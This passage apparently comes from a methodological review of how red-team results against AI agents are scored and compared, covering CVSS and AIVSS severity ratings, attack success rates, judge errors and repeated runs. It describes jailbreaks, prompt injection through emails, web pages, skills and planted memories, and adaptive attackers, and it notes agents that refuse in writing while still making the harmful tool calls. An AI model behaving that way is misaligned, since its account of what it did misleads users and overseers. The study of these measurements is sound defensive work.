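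Wunder and colleagues conclude that the scoring questions and their documentation matter more than the raters' backgrounds. The low figure of 12% doesn't establish this on its own, because they may not have measured the personal traits that matter. But the follow-up supports their conclusion, since people disagreed with their own earlier ratings. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that experience improved accuracy, but it left out the scope question because even the designers of CVSS had trouble answering it.

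The guidance is also hard to use. It is spread over three documents, and about 30% of participants had never read any of them. When asked what the availability question covers, 57% chose an answer that wrongly included the availability of data, and only 38% chose the correct one. Clearer documents might help, at least with questions like user action, where the guidance already contains an answer. The scope guidance has examples, but participants who had studied them said they were still confused.

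Most participants knew about these problems, but at least three-quarters still called CVSS a useful tool, and over 70% intended to continue using it. They valued a common way to tell clients how serious a flaw is, and several thought it good enough for rough prioritisation. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." Red teams therefore have good reason to publish their answers to its eight questions along with the score, so that a client can see when two reports disagree only about, say, whether reading an email counts as user action.

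Companies may also rate flaws more consistently than individuals do. More than half of the participants said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores, but each person answered the survey alone.

### Conflicting scores in published records

Published severity scores contain many inconsistencies too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *The Flaw Within*, examined 124,034 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They used software to group entries whose descriptions had the same meaning, and found 12,866 entries, about 10%, in groups with conflicting scores. Of the 2,234 groups of entries with identical wording, 528, nearly a quarter, contained different scores.

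Some of these conflicts are plainly rating errors. Two entries use the same words to describe an attacker who persuades a user to click a crafted link. One scores 5.4 and correctly lists user action as necessary, while the other scores 4.3 and lists it as unnecessary.

In other cases, the description is wrong and the scores are right. Three entries for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product share one description but have scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. Zhang and colleagues looked up the original reports and found three different flaws, each with a reasonable score. Someone had probably copied the first description into the other two entries. The total of 12,866 therefore includes some entries whose scores are right. The software also makes mistakes, with 79% accuracy on a sample the researchers had sorted by hand.

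The database entries differed most often on what privileges an attacker needs, and rarely on scope. This is surprising, because the survey participants disagreed badly about scope. The database's analysts may share a habit of answering the scope question in a certain way, which would make their scores consistent without bringing them closer to anyone else's.

Companies can also get different priorities by choosing a different scoring system. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little, even on which vulnerabilities belonged at the top of the list. But they measure different things: CVSS rates severity, another recommends how urgently to act, and the other two estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. An easily exploited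 flaw that does little damage should rank high on one scale and low on another, so this study is weak evidence of how reliable raters are.

### Severity scales for AI agents

CVSS may be a poor fit for some attacks on agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) compares it with a new risk scale for "skills", which are add-on packages for agents. Skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, although an AI judge flagged them as suspicious. According to the paper, the danger lay in instructions for the agent to send data out, which conventional scoring does not capture.

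OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Huang announced the current version in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Raters first score the flaw with CVSS 4.0, which replaces the scope question with separate questions about harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems. This removes a confusing term, but raters still have to decide where the email assistant ends and the other systems begin.

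Next, they give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics, such as how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The total determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 they add to the CVSS score. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals through conversation. The CVSS score is 2.1, which leaves a gap of 7.9. The ten characteristics add up to 6.5 out of 10, and OWASP also multiplies by 0.97 because it assumes that a working demonstration of the attack exists. This adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the final score is 7.1, or "high".

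If a second rater gave one characteristic half a point less, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, or "medium". Raters can also multiply the score by 0.83 for partial protections or 0.67 for strong ones, and partial protections would reduce the 7.1 to 5.9. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and advises users to compare severity bands instead of decimals.

The addition also bunches scores near the top of the scale. The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, but every final AIVSS score is between 7.1 and 10.0. If other flaws in agents score as high, raters may agree on the severity band more often with AIVSS simply because they rarely use the lower bands.

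At least one study has tested whether people using AIVSS agree on severity. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used AIVSS to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They then used eight raters to test whether independent experts would arrive at the same severity bands.

Some of the agreement in a test like this is due to chance, and that share could be substantial if most of the threats belong in the same band. Only 8 of the 48 threats reached the high band in any set-up. To find out whether AIVSS is more reliable than CVSS, researchers would need the same people to rate the same red-team findings with both scales.

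Software vendors and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have their own severity scales. No published study appears to have tested how closely raters agree when they apply those scales to AI agents.

Some researchers use language models as raters instead. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes how researchers used existing scoring systems to rate 56 attacks on language models. Three AI models answered the scoring questions, and the researchers averaged their answers, which hides any disagreement between the models.

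*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports agreement among three AI models that used a scale to grade an agent's harmful actions. Each model matched the reference rating more than 85% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But all three rated every one of the most serious cases two levels too low. In these cases, the agent sent something to an outsider and a later step made the harm worse. The models' ratings accounted for the outside message but not the escalation.

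## What an attack success rate measures and when two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, even when everyone has counted the successful attacks correctly. For example, a buyer will probably conclude that an email assistant with a rate of 12% is safer than one with a rate of 31%, but that may not follow from the rates.

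They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate the chance that a future patient will survive, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call that chance the estimand. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one, the two figures would estimate different quantities, and enrolling more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

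### The quantity behind the rate

An attack success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues ask a team to define that kind of attack by specifying three things. The success criterion defines the behaviour that counts as harm. The distribution of attack goals states which harms the attacker seeks and how much weight each one gets. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. For the email assistant, the criterion might be that a private file reaches an outside address, the goals might be to obtain the files that thieves would most want, and the conditions might let the attacker send ten emails without seeing the assistant's instructions. The team must also say how it combines the attempts at each goal into one result.

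Readers can compare two attack success rates if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate validly measures its own quantity. A quantity can be precisely defined and still not be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a team could define harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

The two tests don't have to follow the same procedure for their rates to be comparable. If a red team spends a week writing emails tailored to one assistant and another week doing the same for a second, the emails will differ, but both rates can estimate how often an attacker with a week to prepare would succeed. A comparison can also be misleading when the procedures are identical. If one assistant's developer has trained its model on a published set of attack emails, sending that set to both assistants measures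 resistance to unfamiliar attacks only in the other assistant.

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces measurements. Many red teams only look for examples of failure, including kinds nobody had anticipated. The problem arises when someone reports the number of leaks as a percentage of the number of emails, because that percentage depends on what the testers happened to try.

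Chouldechova et al. (2024) were stricter in an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, concluding that these rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper is more useful to a red team because it explains what would make a comparison valid. It presents the two conditions together as sufficient, so a comparison that fails one may still give the right answer by luck.

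### Repeated attempts at one goal

Let p be the one-shot chance of achieving a particular goal, such as getting the assistant to forward the payroll file. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, the rate is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. An attacker could make 392 attempts by sending the same email to 392 employees. Each email would have a 1% chance of getting the assistant to leak the file, and the company would have a 98% chance of at least one leak, so both rates are correct for the same assistant.

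The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested their own method and an established one on the model Llama 2 13B-Chat. Their method had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the other, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

The two rates measured different things. The established method rewrote each request over 500 steps, and the researchers collected a single response to the final version. For their own method, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. So 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt, while 0.89 is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. Chouldechova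 and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken 392 of the 500 rewritten versions and counted a success if any of them worked.

A comparison can still be useful despite a mismatch like this. Extra attempts can only raise a rate, so if the method with one attempt had scored higher, the mismatch could not have explained its lead. But the method with 392 attempts scored higher, and its extra attempts could account for the whole gap.

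To test how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request under each one. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as randomness increased. Much of the 2023 method's success therefore seems to come from repeated sampling, and less from finding settings that make the model more likely to comply on any one try.

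Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether plain repetition could match more elaborate jailbreaks. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had compared 17 methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of sending the unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, most methods scored below 60%, and the best reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not exactly comparable, but a new method needs to beat 50 plain repetitions before anyone credits its design.

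The 0.83 is a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is, because many of the 160 requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Chu and colleagues used the same requests, so their published jailbreak rates have this weakness too.

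### Averages over many goals

The any-of-K formula applies to one goal, but red teams usually report an average over many goals. Two assistants with the same average one-shot rate can have very different any-of-K rates, because repeated attempts only help with goals the attacker has some chance of achieving. In each row below, the average one-shot rate is 5%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
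|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every goal | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for one goal in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An engineer could repair the assistant in the last row by fixing its weakness on one goal in 20, whereas the assistant in the top row is slightly vulnerable on every goal. A report that gave only the one-shot rate would make the two look identical.

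The top row, which puts the average one-shot rate into the formula, also gives the highest any-of-K rate that independent attempts could produce. Any variation between goals makes the actual rate lower, because the any-of-K rate rises more slowly as p increases. Raising one goal's chance from 5% to 10% therefore adds less to the any-of-K rate than lowering another's from 5% to zero removes.

Attack success rates against real agents fall well below this ceiling. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had a 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The shortfall suggests that some goals were much harder than others, though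 it could also arise if attempts tended to fail together rather than independently.

Variation between goals can even reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts increases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini. One had the higher success rate with a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Red teams that stopped at one attempt and at 15 would therefore rank the attacks differently, and each ranking would be correct for that number of attempts.

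For any single goal, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over goals shrinks more slowly, because the easy goals fall early and leave the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average can follow a power law when enough goals have very small one-shot chances. Feng and colleagues assume that the one-shot chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large K, the share of goals still unachieved is then roughly

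C × K^(−α),

where C and α are constants that describe how the chances are spread. A small α means that many goals are nearly impossible and the rate climbs slowly.

Feng and colleagues used this rule to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per goal. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of goals not achieved fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. Under the same rule, it would fall to about 21% after 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 79%. This projection is rough because Feng and colleagues worked with chatbots and assumed that attempts were independent, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law.

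A team can avoid some of this guesswork by recording the result of every attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends reporting how the chance of success varies between goals, as well as the rate at one value of K. If attempts are independent, a reader can then calculate the any-of-K rate for any number of attempts.

### Errors by the judge

Two teams can aim at the same quantity and still report different rates because their judges make mistakes. Suppose attacks truly succeed at a rate a. The judge correctly recognises a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the successes, and wrongly counts a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures as successes. The successes contribute TPR × a to the reported rate and the failures contribute FPR × (1 − a), so

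expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured attack success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These numbers determine the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each system.

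| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. More testing would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Knowing that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison safe.

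Judges make more mistakes on some models and jailbreaks than on others. Some researchers noticed that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A jailbreak can also confuse a model into producing nonsense that a judge labels as compliance, which makes more confusing jailbreaks look more effective.

If a team knows the error rates, it can reverse the formula:

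a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled. But a team that measured the judge's errors on system A and applied them to B would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, further from the true 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If TPR exceeds FPR by only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

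False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a true rate of 1% would appear as 5.9%, and a true rate of zero as 5%. Judges that miss most failures instead understate the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that judged customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, so a reported rate near zero was weak evidence that the true rate was low.

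Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3.5% of responses, independently each time, then after 50 attempts it will have flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests, even if the model never complied. Chouldechova and colleagues got the same rate from plain repetition. They used the judge from the 2023 comparison, whose creators had found that it accepted some responses containing no words and had filtered those out. Very random sampling settings may well produce more such responses. Judge error could therefore account for some of the 83%, and for some of the any-of-50 rates of the jailbreaks that plain repetition was compared with.

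### What agents add

Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from chatbots, where an attack is usually one request and one response. With agents, there are more ways for two red teams to measure different quantities.

Suppose each malicious email has a 4% chance of making the assistant forward something to an outsider, and that half of those times the assistant sends the file the attacker wants, whichever it is, to the right address. One red team allows 50 attempts per file and counts a success if any attempt gets anything forwarded. It would expect to report 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Another allows one attempt per file and counts a success only if the right file goes to the right address, so it would expect to report 2%. Both results are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from the two numbers alone that they describe the same assistant.

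An attack success rate also depends on the agent's set-up, so one model can have several rates. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *ANGLER* that their results on web agents describe the model together with its prompt, what it can see of a page, the actions it can take and the number of steps allowed. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

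Attack success rates also depend on what the attacker can access. Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack that placed malicious content in a web page, and agents rarely clicked on it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in at most 2.3% of cases under any of the four, and GPT-6.1 Sol in at most 5.4%. When the attacker could add text to the user's own instruction, however, about a third of attacks succeeded against each model. A team whose threat model covers only web pages would therefore call these agents robust, despite their vulnerability to attacks through the user's instruction.

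Teams must also decide how far an agent has to go before an attack counts as a success. Huang and colleagues found that agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but only 17.1% of runs ended with the harmful change complete and still in place. Under their rule, an attack counts as a failure if the agent undoes the harm before finishing. This rule is reasonable for a changed display setting, but less so for a private document that was public for a minute, because someone may have copied it.

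Rules that check what an agent changed should produce fewer false positives than a model acting as judge, but a strict rule can miss real harm even when it is applied consistently. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises AgentDojo's rules on these grounds. If the attacker wants every unread email forwarded and the agent forwards all but one, AgentDojo records the attack as a failure, even though nearly all the emails leaked.

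The mix of attack goals can change a success rate as much as the choice of agent does. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer to the user, while others aimed to change something in an application.

| Agent's model | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals | All goals |
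|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% | 65.2% |

These figures imply that about 70% of the goals were answer-only. If the proportions had been reversed, the overall rate for Sonnet 5 would have been about 18%, even with the same agent and equally skilled attackers. Sonnet 5 was harder to attack than GPT-5.5 on both kinds of goal. But if one team had tested Sonnet 5 only on answers and another had tested GPT-5.5 only on state changes, they would have reported 41% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5, and a buyer comparing those rates would have picked GPT-5.5, the more vulnerable agent.

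It is also unclear which attempts belong in the denominator of an agent's attack success rate. A chatbot always receives the attacker's request, but an agent may finish its task without opening the malicious email. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that the odds of success fell roughly threefold each time the hidden text was moved one tool call later, from the first call to the third. Anthropic counts successes as a share of the attacks that the agent actually encountered. This suits a developer measuring how well the model resists attacks, but a company estimating how often it will lose a file should also count the emails the agent never opened.

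Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment and produced an attack success rate of 1.4%. Gray Swan's rate for 100 attempts against the same model was 63%. The tests used different attacks and safeguards. They also counted differently, because Anthropic's rate is the share of encountered attacks that succeeded, while Gray Swan's is how often at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. An average of 1.4 successes per 100 attacks could mean that attacks succeeded once or twice in nearly every environment, or repeatedly in a few and never in most. Anthropic's rate could therefore be very high or very low if it were counted the way Gray Swan counts.

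The denominator can also change partway through an attack. Some attacks plant a false memory that an agent uses in a later session. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calculates the success rate of these attacks by multiplying how often the agent stores the memory, how often it retrieves a stored memory, and how often it acts on a retrieved one. If these rates were 80%, 50% and 50%, the full attack would succeed 20% of the time. A team that started its test with the memory already stored would report 25%, and one that also ensured the agent retrieved it would report 50%.

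The attempts in a realistic attack are rarely independent, because an attacker who sees one email fail will change the next one. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections collected from real websites once per task, GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 0.5% and 2.1% respectively. When an automated attacker could revise each injection for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for Sonnet 5, reversing the order.

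Repetition alone can't explain the 65% success rate against GPT-5.5. The replayed injections succeeded on 5 of the 1,024 tasks, and 64 independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 27% of tasks at most. Even if the true one-shot rate were twice as high, the ceiling would be 47%, so the revisions must have made the attacks better. After each failure, though, the automated attacker received an analysis of what the agent had done. A stranger emailing a company's assistant would normally see only whether a reply or a file came back, so the 65% estimates the success of a much better-informed attacker.

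## Experiments that repeat a test and change one part of it

Of the five sources of variation in a red-team result, the judge is the easiest to change on its own, because a second judge can score the saved responses without repeating the attacks.

### A second judge for the same responses

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, did this with Garak, a free program that sends known attacks to a language model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack three times against each of three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's own judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for phrases that signal a refusal. Erez and colleagues had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same responses, and calculated how often the two verdicts differed:

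D = (responses that the two judges classify differently) / (all responses).

This disagreement rate was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

Changing the judge can move the attack success rate by at most D, and even a high D may leave the rate unchanged. Suppose two judges disagree on 20 of 100 responses, so D is 20%. If one judge counts all 20 as successes and the other counts none, their rates differ by 20 percentage points. If each counts ten that the other rejects, their rates are the same.

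To estimate which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, which didn't see the other verdicts. They told it to identify the attack's goal, check whether the response met it, and then decide. In the 22 categories with high disagreement, Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time, though Garak's judges did better in four of those categories. A majority vote of three language models matched GPT-5.2 88% of the time, so adding judges didn't help.

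These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which may be wrong. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels. It counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones, often because it treated a partly decoded message as complete. If Grok-4.1 makes the same mistake on a response, the two models will agree and its wrong label will count as correct.

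Erez and colleagues conclude that reported rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They get this range by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, so 33 points is an upper limit for those two judges.

Judges look less accurate when researchers compare them with people on difficult cases. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 chatbot responses to attacks. Four safety judges did little better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. However, another judge had already flagged all 6,642 responses as harmful, and people agreed with only about 22% of those flags. The study therefore left out the plain refusals that judges usually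 classify correctly, so its result doesn't measure a judge's accuracy over a whole test.

Judges' mistakes on the difficult cases can still change which attack looks strongest. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms. That attack tried thousands of variations of each request, which gave the judge many chances to count a failure as a success. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right.

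### Repeated verdicts and repeated attacks

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four automated jailbreak methods on five small to mid-sized open models, using two versions of the safety judge Llama Guard. They varied the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the temperatures of the target and the judge, and the number of harmful verdicts needed to count an attack as successful.

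Most studies count an attack as successful after one harmful verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack on another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates. This is probably true for some borderline responses, but the stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, also rejects real successes. If a judge correctly calls a response harmful nine times in ten, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 35% (0.9^10). Requiring only a majority of the ten verdicts would balance false alarms and missed successes more evenly.

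With the judge's temperature at zero, the tenth verdict always matched the first. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, occurred when success required ten harmful verdicts. The paper's introduction describes this change as inflation, although its results show a decrease. A judge at temperature zero gives more repeatable results, but it will also repeat its mistakes.

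The sizes of these effects are uncertain. According to the results section, the evaluation set had ten prompts, so one changed outcome could move the rate for a single seed by 10 percentage points. Changing the seed moved most rates by up to 20 points, and some by as much as 50. The appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000, but nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 2%, as expected with ten prompts and five seeds.

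Red teams can also make attacks more reliable by retesting them before the final test. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded ten times in a row during the search, later success rates rose by 12 to 30 points. Two teams using the same published method could therefore get quite different results if only one rechecked its attacks.

### Repeated runs of agents

The overall success rate of attacks on an agent can stay the same while the attacks that succeed change. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks hidden in agents' add-on skills and accompanying files. They ran the same 60 cases, ten for each of six kinds of risk, three times against GPT-5.4 in the coding program Codex. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

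| Kind of risk | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading information | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding its authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaking data or corrupting output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Unsafe memory, auditing or recovery | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Using poisoned knowledge or dependencies | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The first two runs have the same total, but at least 12 of the 60 cases must have changed outcome between them. The second run gained at least six successes involving leaks and misplaced trust, and lost at least six involving three other kinds of risk. If two red teams had each submitted one of these runs, they would have reported the same rate, but together they would have listed at least 31 weaknesses, with at most 19 appearing on both lists.

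Ordinary coding work shows a similar pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall score varied little across five runs, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 tests, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. An engineer checking whether a particular weakness is fixed therefore needs to repeat the test for it, even if the overall score is stable.

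Rates from small tests are less stable. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tries to manipulate agents through conversation. For six combinations of model and scenario, the standard deviation of the success rate over three repeats averaged 7.1 percentage points and reached 11.5. The published rates are consistent with groups of only six or ten tasks, so a different outcome on one or two tasks could explain most of the spread.

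*Divide and Inject* (2026) reports a larger test, with 81 pairs of tasks and attack goals. The researchers used two methods to search for attacks and repeated the whole search three times on each of four models. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points, and one method had the higher average on all four models. A test of this size can show that one method is much stronger, but a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

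Engineers can also use repeated runs to measure how dependable a result is. In the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If an attack behaved like this, the 52.9% would be the relevant figure for a thief who could retry, and an engineer trying to reproduce the leak would often fail.

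A red team should also run its scenarios without the attack. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compares 9,449 pairs of runs by web agents. Both runs in a pair had the same task and seed, but only one included an attack. The agent failed only in the attacked run in 29.1% of pairs, only in the clean run in 5.5%, and in both in 16.6%. The failure rate was therefore about 46% with the attack and 22% without it, so the attack added about 24 points. A team without clean runs might have attributed the full 46% to the attack.

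Each run also needs to start in a fresh environment. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), researchers ran each injection 50 times, each time in a new container (an isolated software environment), and read all 1,200 transcripts. Even with 50 runs, the measured success rate is fairly uncertain. If an injection's true success rate on a single attempt is 20%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 9% and 31%.

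### Checking what the agent did

A chatbot's judge has to interpret text, but an agent also leaves a record of its tool calls. A rule can check that record to see whether the email assistant sent the payroll file to an outside address, whatever the assistant wrote about it. A judge that read only the text would call an agent safe if it refused an unsafe request in writing but still made the tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models did this, in some cases for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

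Judges can make the opposite mistake. In 13.4% of the pairs in *AdvSim2Real* where the verdict changed, the agent had taken the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. For example, a web page might display a false notice that a submission had failed, and the agent would repeat this to the user.

Judges seem to disagree much less when they check an agent's actions, at least when the harm is specific. Jin and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each of their 155 attack cases, then had GPT-5.5 judge the same runs from the agents' actions and files without seeing the rules' results. The two methods agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of cases for three agents. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, the attack success rate was 44.5% according to the rules and 42.6% according to GPT-5.5. These differences are much smaller than most in the Garak study, though the attacks were different and Jin and colleagues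 had designed their cases to be checkable.

When attacks rarely work, two scoring methods can agree on 94% of cases and still disagree about many of the successes. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the rules counted 24 successes and GPT-5.5 counted 26. They disagreed on nine cases, nearly a third of those that either method had counted as a success.

Comparisons with human judgments suggest that language models can judge agents' actions well if the question is clear. *SynChain* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs and counted a failed attack as a success in the other four. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people used specific safety criteria to judge 216 runs of agents operating computers. They agreed on 210, and the automated judge differed from them on eight of those.

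Broader questions produce more disagreement, even between people. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether agents had respected the stated authority and safety boundaries throughout each of 160 conversations. The two people agreed on 80% of the conversations, and the model judge agreed with individual people 78% of the time. A better judge could not reduce this disagreement much unless the researchers first defined the boundaries more precisely. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) similarly found that models reviewing coding agents' logs matched people well on concrete checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

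Judge errors can also differ between two conditions of the same experiment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a human check of 855 pairs of agent responses. In each pair, one response was written with access to stored memories and the other without.

| | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
| Human | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |

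The judge missed very few unsafe responses, but it wrongly marked more safe responses as unsafe when the agent had memories. These errors would have made the danger of giving an agent memory look nearly twice as large.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than people did in the same kind of conversations. GPT-5 tended to give agents credit for partial effort, which helped it judge whether they had reached their goals but led it to overlook risks.

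Several tests now score runs with rules where possible and use a language model only for the remaining questions. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), rules check the tool calls, and a model receives only a piece of free text, such as the body of an email, and one yes-or-no question about it. *TACT-Bench* (2026) uses the final state of a database to determine whether harm occurred. It uses a model only to check whether a safe run included an explicit refusal, so the model's mistakes can't change the attack success rate.

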